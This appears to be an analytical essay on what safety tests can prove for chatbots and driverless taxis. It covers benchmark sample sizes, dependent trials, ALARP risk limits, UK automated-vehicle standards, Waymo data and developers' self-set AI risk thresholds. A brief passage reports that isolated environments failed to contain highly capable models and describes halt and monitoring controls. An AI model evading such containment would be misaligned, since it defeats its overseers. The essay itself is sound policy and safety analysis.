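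Many public safety benchmarks for chatbots are too small to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would still get a perfect score 73.1% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 harmful requests, and 59.4% of the time on AdvBench, which has 520. The largest set in the review has 2,100 prompts, which is still too few to rule out that rate even at 95% confidence. A perfect score on AdvBench does show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in 174.

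### When trials are not independent

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and the tester draws them at random from the situations the system will meet. Both assumptions often fail for AI systems, so the number of trials needed can be much higher.

Tests often provide less evidence than the number of items suggests, because the items resemble each other. Suppose a tester writes 300 requests and rewords each one ten times to get 3,000. If the chatbot always treats the ten versions alike, she has only 300 independent observations. A perfect score then rules out a failure rate of one in 100, but not one in 1,000. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a sliding scale from this case to one where the answers within a group are unrelated and all 3,000 count as independent. In between, statisticians often divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of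 items in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 545 independent ones. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) points out that people who write adversarial prompts often produce such groups by developing prompts step by step around a known weakness.

Repeating the same prompt is still useful, because language models choose their words partly at random, so they may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimates of the failure rate were close to zero after a few samples and rose with more. But a tester learns little about other prompts from a thousand answers to one prompt. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of how AI agents cope with faulty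 tools, used the same 24 tasks for every model and every kind of fault, so it based its conclusions on an analysis that groups the results by task.

Trials can also affect each other directly. In a long conversation, a chatbot reads its earlier answers before writing the next one. Separate requests may share a user or a stored copy of an earlier result. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), 2,000 such responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials. The same problem arises for taxis, since neighbouring miles share a route, weather and traffic. A thousand braking trials on one dry afternoon provide little evidence about braking on wet roads.

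These effects can be large in current systems. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use computers, applies several checks to each task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 66.7% of the individual checks. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed every check on 13.8% of the tasks, but it did so on 28.7%. Its failures were concentrated in the same tasks, so a tester who counted each check as a separate trial would overstate her evidence. Dependence can also be hard to spot. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found dependence between answers that shared a prompt or a random seed (the number that starts a model's random choices), even though the total number of correct answers varied just as it would if the answers were independent.

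### What each mistake costs

Error probabilities describe how often a test goes wrong. To decide whether to approve a system, a regulator also has to compare the harm from wrongly approving it with the harm from wrongly rejecting it. The usual rule, the Bayes criterion, is to choose the option with the best expected outcome (Jeffrey, 1956, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*).

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the taxi is unsafe. Let L_approve be the loss from approving it if it is unsafe, and L_refuse the loss from refusing it if it is safe. A correct decision costs nothing. The expected loss is p × L_approve if the regulator approves and (1 − p) × L_refuse if she refuses, so she should approve only if

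p < L_refuse / (L_approve + L_refuse).

If wrongful approval is 99 times as bad as wrongful refusal, the cut-off is 1%. If it is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 10%. The regulator has to say how many months without a safe taxi service would be as bad as one death, but she does not have to put a monetary value on a death, because only the ratio matters.

The probabilities p and α are easy to confuse. The error probability α is the chance that an unsafe taxi passes the test, while p is the chance that a taxi which has passed is unsafe, which also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose experts know that the taxi fails either once in 1,000 trials, which is unsafe, or once in 10,000, which is safe, and initially consider the two equally likely. After 2,995 trials without a failure, the probability that the taxi is unsafe is 6.3%. It has passed the test at α = 0.05,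 but a regulator with a 1% cut-off should still refuse it. She would need about 5,100 trials without a failure, or about 2,440 with a 10% cut-off. If the experts had initially been 90% sure that the taxi was unsafe, the 1% cut-off would require about 7,540.

### Judgements made before the final test

All these calculations start from a count of failures. Douglas extends Rudner's argument to the decisions that produce such counts. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They gave rats small daily doses for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Pathologists re-evaluated the female rats' slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations gave different numbers of tumours. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed on how to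 classify some of them and decided by majority vote.

In a study of rats given dioxin, a pathologist who calls every borderline liver slide harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. Calling them all cancerous will raise some false alarms, and industry may pay for unnecessary rules. Douglas concludes that pathologists should consider these consequences when they decide how to treat borderline slides. Hiding which rats received which dose would help if the borderline slides were spread evenly across the groups, but most came from rats on the higher doses, whose livers also showed signs of poisoning that a pathologist would recognise.

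Choosing a model also raises the question of how much evidence is enough. Some toxicologists assumed that dioxins cause no cancer below a certain dose, and others assumed that the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. A study with only 50 female rats at each dose could not settle the question, because it could not detect an extra risk of 1%. Countries that assumed a safe dose set dioxin limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not.

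For Douglas, wanting a claim to be true is still a bad reason to believe it. Values have a role only because the scientist may be wrong, and they matter little when the chance of error is tiny or when an error would affect nobody outside the research.

Testers of AI systems face many borderline cases. A taxi may stop so late that its bumper brushes the dummy's sleeve, or a chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a poison but name a book that does. In a test that allows no failures, classifying one such case can decide the result. A tired grader's decision may therefore matter more than the choice of α, even if the tester chose α carefully.

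### Reporting a probability instead of a verdict

Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first premise. He argued that scientists should work out how probable hypotheses are, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to the people who use them. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor inoculating children needs to be surer that it is safe than a vet inoculating pet monkeys. If the scientist accepts the batch on evidence good enough only for monkeys, she endangers children. If she rejects it because the evidence is too weak for children, the vet loses a vaccine he could reasonably have used. But she can tell them both how probable it is that the batch is safe, and each can decide whether that is high enough. This approach seems well suited to language models, since a company may sell one model to both a games studio and a hospital.

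Rudner had anticipated the reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports that a probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists have no more business accepting hypotheses about probabilities than accepting any others. But he counted this among the weightiest objections to his view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. Magnus (2018), in *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence*, adds that reporting a range does not avoid the problem. A wide range is less likely to be wrong but also less useful, and a range from 0 to 1 is certain to be right but useless. To choose the width, a scientist has to weigh the harm of being wrong against the harm of being unhelpful.

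Rudner's answer is correct, but a scientist who reports a probability still leaves much more of the decision to others than one who reports a verdict. The doctor and the vet can both accept her probability and still disagree about what to do. A more practical difficulty is that the probability depends on what the experts believed before the trials. In the taxi example, experts who started with even odds arrived at 6.3%. Experts who started out 90% sure that the taxi was unsafe would report 38% after the same trials.

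### Hedging until the claim is safe

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists can avoid these value judgements without assigning probabilities. They can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. If the data are ambiguous, they can report a range of readings, and if two models are plausible, they can give the results of both. They can also vary the error probability and report what follows from each choice, in the form "if we deem these error probabilities acceptable, then …". Betz's example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance for its authors, which lists six levels of understanding, from a poorly known process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a suitable kind of statement for each. Such statements could still be wrong, but Betz argues that they can be as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic, which nobody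 hesitates to use in making policy.

Magnus objects that scientists still have to decide how much to hedge, and quotes the philosopher Stephen John's warning that complete security would lead to "policy-impotence". A laboratory that says only that the taxi might or might not be safe avoids every error but tells no one anything useful. The objection is weaker against conditional claims. "If we accept a 5% error probability, these trials rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000" is both secure and useful, provided that the trials were independent and representative.

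According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, Betz's proposal does not address value judgements at earlier stages of research. That seems a little unfair, since his suggestion to report a range of readings would cover the doubtful rat livers. But it would not cover decisions that scientists make without noticing, and Betz says that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty.

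Another reply is that values affect how much evidence scientists require without making science less objective. Rudner asked how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. If they wanted to be surer than usual because a mistake would have been so terrible, their values made them more careful without distorting their evidence. On this view, values can only raise the usual threshold. But the cost-of-error formula can lower it when refusal is the worse mistake. If wrongly withholding a flood-warning system is four times as bad as wrongly approving it, a regulator should approve the system even if it is probably faulty, as long as the chance of a fault is below 80%. Defenders of the reply could say that she would be acting on the hypothesis that the system works without accepting it as scientifically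 established. That may be right, but it relies on the separation between believing and acting that Jeffrey proposed.

### What a test laboratory can do

A test laboratory could follow Betz's advice more easily than Jeffrey's. To report the probability that a taxi is unsafe, it would need starting odds, and the firm and its critics would probably never agree on them. But it can report conditional results from the test data alone. After 2,995 independent trials without a failure, it could report a failure rate below one in 1,000 at α = 0.05, below about one in 650 at α = 0.01, and below about one in 430 at α = 0.001. A regulator can then combine the trial results with her own starting odds and apply her own cut-off. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that a laboratory already has the data it needs to report such limits.

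*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested software that turns plain English into engineering models. The software had no failures in 604 cases, and the paper reports with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.5% for similar cases, but not for every possible input.

AI developers' own reports are often harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined published results of zero or nearly zero. One from OpenAI came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic and Google counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each task for Anthropic and between 5 and 30 for Google. The formula assumes independent trials, so a reader cannot put any of these numbers directly into it. Some zeros were reported without the number of trials, so a reader cannot learn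 much from them.

A laboratory that wants others to be able to use its results should therefore publish how it chose the trials, which ones share a prompt or a location, and when it had planned to stop. It can score the borderline cases twice, once as passes and once as failures. If the taxi meets the standard both ways, the sleeve doesn't affect the result. If the taxi meets it only when those cases count as passes, the regulator can see that the result depends on the sleeve and decide for herself whether to count it as a failure.

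Some customers will want a simple pass or fail, which the laboratory can give if the regulator has fixed the failure rate, the error probability and the scoring rules in advance. Its staff then apply a value judgement that someone else has made. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Isaac Levi defended scientists in a similar way in 1960. He argued that scientists who join a profession commit themselves to its rules of inference and do not weigh the consequences afresh each time. But whoever writes the rules must still make the value judgement, and a customary 5% error probability is unlikely to suit both a film recommender and a driverless taxi.

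The laboratory cannot refer every decision to the regulator. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 possible analyses, more than any regulator will read, so the staff have to judge which choices could matter. They may also have to act before the report is ready. If a taxi does something alarming on the second day of a six-week test, while the same model is carrying passengers elsewhere, the staff have to decide whether to call the regulator that day.

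## How much risk is acceptable

A laboratory can show that a driverless taxi fails to stop for fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, but somebody else has to decide whether that rate is low enough. Engineers in older industries make such decisions by estimating the risk, reducing it as far as they reasonably can, and comparing what remains with a limit. Almost every step in this procedure involves a value judgement.

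### Probability, severity and "reasonably practicable"

Engineers usually define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. This definition comes from an international guide for writers of technical safety standards. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) explains that harm in this guide means injury to people or damage to property or the environment.

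For a driverless car, engineers split the probability of an accident into three parts: how often a fault occurs, how much of the time the car is in a situation where the fault could hurt someone, and how often nothing prevents the accident. Suppose the main camera fails once in 10,000 hours, a pedestrian is in the car's path 2% of the time, and the backup sensor misses one pedestrian in ten. The car will then hit a pedestrian because of a camera failure once in five million hours, since 0.0001 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0000002. A backup that missed only one in a hundred would cut this to once in 50 million hours. If the engineers plan no further measures, that rate is the residual risk.

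Some industries compare the residual risk with a published number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Offshore oil operators came under the same rule after the Piper Alpha disaster.

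The English Court of Appeal explained "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road fell in. An employer has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. This favours safety more than an ordinary cost-benefit calculation does, because a measure can cost more than it is worth and still be compulsory. If C is the cost of the measure, B is the value of the harm it would prevent, and k is the size of disproportion that counts as gross, the employer has to adopt the measure unless

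C > k × B.

Suppose a heat-sensing camera for every taxi would cost the firm £5 million a year and prevent one death a year, and officials value preventing a death at £2 million. The firm can leave the cameras out if they cost more than k times the value of preventing those deaths. It can do so if k is 1, as in an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, or 2, but if k is 3 the limit is £6 million and the firm has to fit them. The law gives no number for k, so two engineers could agree on the cost and the lives saved and still disagree about whether the firm has done enough.

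| Step | What engineers can find out | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Define harm | What the system can cause | Which effects count as harm |
| Estimate probability | How often faults occur | How cautious to be where data are thin |
| Rate severity | What injuries a collision causes | How bad each injury is compared with a death |
| Set limits | What risks people already run | Which risks nobody may impose, and which are too small to matter |
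| Apply ALARP | What a further measure costs and how much risk it removes | What preventing a death is worth, and which disproportion is gross |
| Accept the residual risk | How large it is | Whether the activity is worth that risk, and who may say so |

Risk limits can look like measurements because people often base them on the risks of daily life. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. He reasoned that people normally accept risks of that size in routine living (quoted in Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*). But, as Hansson warned, a risk is not acceptable just because people accept it.

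The ALARP rule also does not address whether the activity is worth having. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, point out that it leaves out benefits other than safety. A firm could satisfy the rule by making its taxis as safe as is reasonably practicable, even if the city would rather have buses. Menon and Alexander add that many guidance documents outside the nuclear industry call only for the total risk to be ALARP and give little advice on balancing one risk against another.

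### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain had no limit of this kind for machines that drive. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend changes to the law, spent four years reviewing the subject and reported in January 2022. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, lists the three standards on which they had asked for views. A driverless vehicle could have to be:

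- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault; or
- safer, overall, than the average human driver.

A vehicle can meet one of these standards and fail another. If a taxi brakes hard for every plastic bag, other cars might keep hitting it from behind. Those drivers would usually be at fault, so the taxi might meet the second standard while being involved in more injuries than the average driver. Another taxi might beat the average because it never gets tired or drunk, but occasionally make a mistake that no careful person would.

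Everyone who replied to the commissions agreed that driverless vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The commissions left the matter open and recommended that the law require the transport secretary to publish a standard. The government of the time then proposed the careful and competent driver as that standard. In its consultation, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Several wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could drive that well or that the standard would reduce collisions.

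Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels safely if it travels to "an acceptably safe standard", as Nolte and colleagues note, and the transport secretary must explain what that means in a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make driverless vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. Achieving the first aim would not guarantee the second. If very safe driverless taxis drew most of their passengers from buses, which are safer still, deaths could rise.

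The department published its draft principles on 17 June 2026. The Act would have allowed a higher standard, but the draft asks only for safety "equivalent" to that of careful and competent drivers. The Department for Transport gives several reasons:

- This is already better than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless.
- Nobody has defined a higher standard or explained how to measure it. When the department asked what a better than careful driver would do, many of the answers also described a careful one.
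- A draft United Nations regulation, which may come into force in early 2027, uses the same standard. A stricter British rule would give manufacturers extra work and delay the vehicles, along with any lives they might save.

The argument from delay depends on a factual claim as well as a value judgement. Delay leads to more deaths only if the vehicles are safer than the drivers they would replace, and the department has no large British fleet with which to check this. The department expects the vehicles to save more lives if they arrive sooner, but a stricter standard might save more lives per vehicle. Choosing between earlier arrival and a stricter standard means comparing the people who would die during the delay with those who would die later under the weaker standard.

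Eighty individuals and organisations had answered an earlier call for evidence, none of them from universities or disability groups. According to the Department for Transport's summary of the responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), several objected to using human drivers as a benchmark. They argued that the public expects far more of a machine than of a driver, and pointed to the stricter scrutiny of trains and aircraft. Some thought the department was relying too heavily on safety cases written by manufacturers. In the later consultation, the industry body ITS UK supported the draft principles (*Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, 2026).

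The department also paid for six workshops with members of the public. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. Participants gave this benchmark moderate support, and more when they understood that it was higher than average, but they often found the phrase ambiguous. Some suggested using the advanced driving test instead. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more definite version for automated lane-keeping systems, in which a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

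Some people wanted the British standard to be numerical, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department decided against this because British fleets will be too small for several years to produce statistically significant results, police records of collisions are unreliable in some areas, and collisions can be counted only once the vehicles are on the road. The ten draft principles mostly describe behaviour that an examiner can test before then, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and slowing down in bad weather.

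The department assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. This factual assumption may be wrong. A person who signals, keeps her distance and slows down in the rain will almost certainly recognise a child in a dinosaur costume as a child. A car might drive just as carefully in those ways and still fail to recognise the child. The department itself says that driverless vehicles may introduce different risks.

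The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government does not appear to have announced its decision. Even a final standard would leave much for cities to decide. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, lists criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services. These include congestion, accessibility and how the vehicles deal with emergency services, as well as road danger. The committee also discusses taxi drivers' jobs.

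### What Waymo's record shows

For evidence that driverless vehicles can be safer than people, the department turns to Waymo. By January 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles in the United States with nobody at the wheel. The company's researchers compared their crashes with those of human drivers and found reductions of:

- 85% in crashes with serious injuries;
- 92% in crashes that injured pedestrians;
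- 82% in crashes that injured cyclists; and
- 82% in crashes that injured motorcyclists.

A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo supplied the data for that study too. The department describes the methods of both studies as peer reviewed, but warns that the results may not apply to other companies or to British roads. Waymo has expanded a good deal since January 2025, and the figures don't cover its newer cities.

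The department reads these results as a comparison with average drivers, but its own standard is the careful driver. The difference may not matter here. In the invented figures used earlier, careful drivers injured someone a third as often as average ones. A fleet with 15% of the average driver's serious crashes would have less than half as many as those careful drivers. It would fail the stricter standard only if careful drivers also had less than 15% of the average driver's serious crashes. If a fleet meets both standards by this much, nobody has to choose between them, but someone still has to check that the comparison was fair.

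The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven in the United States, so average human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over the distance in Waymo's study. Even zero deaths over that distance would not show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The reduction in serious injuries makes that likely, but a car could be better at avoiding common crashes and worse at avoiding rare fatal ones.

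A single crash can matter more to the public than any of these percentages. On 27 June 2026 a Waymo taxi turning right off the Old Kent Road in London collided with an oncoming motorbike. O'Malley (2026), in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style…*, reports that many people online took a photograph of the crash as conclusive proof that such cars are dangerous. One collision is almost no evidence of how often these cars crash. But it can be good evidence of whether a car met a standard that describes behaviour, because an investigator can ask whether a careful driver would have made that turn. The department says it could use its principles this way after a collision.

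### When pedestrians bear more of the risk

Waymo's results show reductions in every category, with the largest for pedestrians. A regulator might instead face a mix of reductions and increases. In a hypothetical country, replacing human drivers with driverless cars changes the number of deaths each year as follows.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants | 80 | 30 | 50 fewer (−62.5%) |
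| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 | 10 more (+50%) |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 fewer (−40%) |

Total risk has fallen by 40%, but pedestrian deaths have risen by 50%, and pedestrians' share of all deaths has grown from 20% to 50%. The table does not show how any particular person's risk has changed, because most people both walk and ride.

Suppose the country has a million people who all walk the same amount, and 800,000 of them also travel by car. Before the change, someone who rides has a yearly risk of death of 120 in a million, with 100 from riding in the car and 20 from walking. Afterwards, the total is 67.5 in a million. For the 200,000 people who never ride, the risk rises from 20 to 30 in a million, or from four expected deaths a year to six. If everybody rode equally often, nobody's total risk would have gone up. A regulator therefore needs to know who the non-riders are, since they might choose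 to walk or might be unable to afford the fare.

The case for accepting the change is that it will save a net 40 lives a year. Someone who did not know whether she would be a rider would have good reason to choose the new cars, since she would probably be one, and a rider gains more than a non-rider loses. A minister who refuses the new cars also has to justify the additional occupant deaths. Engineers sometimes accept trades of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which allows one risk to increase if risk falls by at least as much elsewhere.

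Menon and Alexander argue that if a system moves risk from some people to others, its makers have to justify the transfer explicitly, even when the overall risk falls. They imagine a car that has fewer collisions but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Part of the difficulty is that pedestrians have not agreed to carry this risk and probably do not know how the cars choose. Menon and Alexander suggest that a car's certification should perhaps include an explanation of how it behaves in such cases.

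In a 2024 paper, Philip Koopman and William Widen also object to judging driverless cars by net harm alone. Nolte and colleagues partly agree, but reply that the usual definition of risk can already cover other concerns if "harm" includes damage to things people value, such as mobility or respect for the law. That would not help much with the pedestrians, because their deaths are already counted, but without regard to who they are. Engineers could count an unfair transfer as a further harm, but somebody would then have to decide how many deaths it is worth.

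Fairness does not settle the matter either. Menon and Alexander distinguish two ways to share out safety improvements. "Fairness in improvement" means reducing every risk by a similar amount. The new cars fail this test badly, because occupant deaths fall by 50 while pedestrian deaths rise by 10. "Fairness in outcome" means bringing every risk to a similar level. The new cars look perfectly fair by this test, because each group has 30 deaths. But an equal number of deaths is not the same as an equal risk, and anyone who uses this test has to say whether it applies to groups, to individuals or to each mile travelled.

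A ban on any increase in anyone's risk would be too strict. Menon and Alexander point out that compulsory vaccination reduces deaths overall but harms a few vulnerable people, and many people who know this still support it. Their support probably depends on believing that the same benefit was impossible without the harm. We should ask whether that is true of the cars. Perhaps they could slow down near pedestrians, which would cause more collisions from behind, so that 42 occupants and 20 pedestrians died each year. The total would be 62 instead of 60, but no group would be worse off than before. Someone who wants the fewest deaths should still prefer 60. Someone who objects to the transfer has to accept two more deaths a year to avoid it, which seems to me much easier to defend than refusing the cars and losing 40 lives.

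The British draft is unclear on this point. The Department for Transport writes that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group of road users, which would rule out the imagined change. But the sixth draft principle is only that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to a group. A 50% increase in the group's deaths might be disproportionate because it is large, or proportionate because total deaths fall by four times that number. Manufacturers and pedestrians would both benefit from knowing which reading the government intends before a car comes up for approval.

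### General-purpose AI has no agreed limit

A driverless taxi does one job and can be compared with a human driver, whereas a general-purpose AI model can write code, give medical advice and help with chemistry, and its developer does not know everything that customers will do with it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to define such thresholds too.

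Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that decisions about overall risk were still underdeveloped. Most companies use capability thresholds. A company might decide, for example, that a model needs stronger safeguards if it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Such a threshold measures only what the model can do, so crossing it shows that a harm is possible, but not how likely it is, how many people would die, or how much of that risk would be acceptable once the safeguards were in place. Companies also differ in whether they treat a threshold as a reason to stop or as a reason to add particular protections.

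Another common method is to ask how much risk a new model adds to some baseline. Companies have used human performance, the world before the model existed, their own previous model, and their competitors' models. A moving baseline can hide a large increase. If a company accepts a 10% increase in risk with each new model, seven such increases will almost double the risk. Ziosi and colleagues also found no agreed way to add up different kinds of risk, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable.

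Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority first set the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions that the approval covers. A tester would then estimate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass if the bound was no higher than δ. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some people will still die. The certificate would be conditional on the authority's choices, which anyone could look up.

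They illustrate the idea with an emergency braking system, for which they borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. The regulator and the developer divide this budget between sources of failure such as glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. If ω is how often each condition occurs, the separate limits have to satisfy

ω₁δ₁ + ω₂δ₂ + ω₃δ₃ ≤ δ.

Suppose there is glare 10% of the time, a scratched lens 1% of the time, and noise always. Limits of 4, 10 and 0.5 failures per billion hours, respectively, would use up the budget exactly, because 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1. Other combinations of limits would also use it up, and the choice between them affects who is at risk. If the sun is low when children walk to school, a higher limit for glare puts more of the risk on them.

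The proposal has practical problems. The sample-size formula requires about 4.6 billion trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a billion at α = 0.01. The tests Levy and Perl recommend start from images that the software has classified correctly and disturb them slightly, so they leave out any pedestrian the software misses in a clear image. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a certificate would not cover fairness, deliberate attacks or conditions outside the approved range, and that they do not know how well the method would work in industry.

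It is also harder to say what δ would mean for a chatbot than for a braking system, which fails when it does not brake. A single failure rate would have the same flaw as a pass-or-fail benchmark, because it would count a slightly rude answer as much as one that helps somebody poison a reservoir. A regulator could set a separate δ for each kind of harm, but would then need to know, for example, how often people ask for help with poison and how often an answer leads to an attack. The order of the two stages is still sound without these numbers, because a regulator who cannot state δ can at least say in advance what evidence would lead her to refuse approval.

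### Developers who set their own limits

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, think that the lack of public limits on risk has suited AI developers. Because no legislature has decided how much risk from AI is tolerable, they argue, the companies have decided for themselves, although they have an interest in the answer. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy technologists should measure risk but not decide how much is acceptable. He saw experts making that decision as a sign of autocracy.

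Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about safety cases. In older industries, a safety case shows that a system meets an existing limit. They object that in Google DeepMind's safety framework, the company bases its target on a safety case, which lets the same people set the limit and argue that they have met it. They are mainly concerned with military systems, but the argument applies to any product whose maker does both.

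OpenAI decides for itself how much risk from its models is acceptable. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, bars the release of a model with "High" capabilities until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For "Critical" capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development. The word "sufficiently" calls for a value judgement, with no number attached. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The thresholds do affect how the company develops its models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, reported early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and described stronger monitoring and security.

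One reason developers work this way is that nobody can yet estimate the risks well enough to use a numerical limit. Raman and colleagues, who are not developers, acknowledge that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe can vary too widely to produce a clear line. A model's capabilities are easier to test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Ziosi and colleagues share some of this doubt, and warn that a safety case for a poorly understood system may create a false sense of safety.

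Competition is another reason. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back on its own can lose ground to its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI also says it wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on capabilities, and it supports Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks under two existing laws, a Californian act and the EU AI Act. But Levy and Perl found that none of the main regulatory frameworks, including the European one, gives a number for acceptable risk.

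OpenAI's practice has become stricter in the past few months. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company tries to contain models during research, tests and monitors them when its own staff use them, and guards against misuse after public release. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and a central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The changes followed an incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the incident showed isolated computing environments were not enough to contain highly capable models. OpenAI also temporarily paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

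These measures probably reduce the risk, and outsiders could test some of them. An auditor could give the order to halt and time the response, but could not tell from the result whether the remaining risk was acceptable, since 35 seconds may be quick enough for one kind of failure and far too slow for another. The developers' reasons also leave Khlaaf and Myers West's main objection unanswered. They explain why a company has had to choose a limit when there is no public one, but not why its choice should bind people who might be harmed and had no say in it. OpenAI's request for legislation suggests that it does not think its own choice should bind them either.

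Khlaaf and Myers West's argument has its own difficulty, because a legislature would have to rely on the same poor probability estimates as the companies. Legislators could still decide matters that do not depend on those estimates, such as who has to approve a release, which harms count, how large a safety margin to require and who bears the burden of proof. Raman and colleagues recommend that governments, companies and affected groups work out thresholds together, leave a margin for error, and aim for thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

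OpenAI's latest proposal, which became public around the start of December 2026, would commit all the leading laboratories to shared thresholds. Before training a model beyond each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, beginning with how well people can monitor the model. The proposal does not yet specify the first threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

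## Which measure of fairness to use

A system can keep total risk low and still treat some people unfairly, as the imagined cars that endangered pedestrians did. Judging fairness also requires a standard, and over the past decade researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical ones, some of which are incompatible with each other. Amsterdam had to choose among them when it built Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for city investigators to examine.

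Outsiders know an unusual amount about Smart Check because Amsterdam gave journalists its code and ran their tests on the city's own records. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the technical analysis. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the people involved.

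### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to the investigations department if it looks suspicious. Investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home, and her payments may be late in the meantime. They find nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations.

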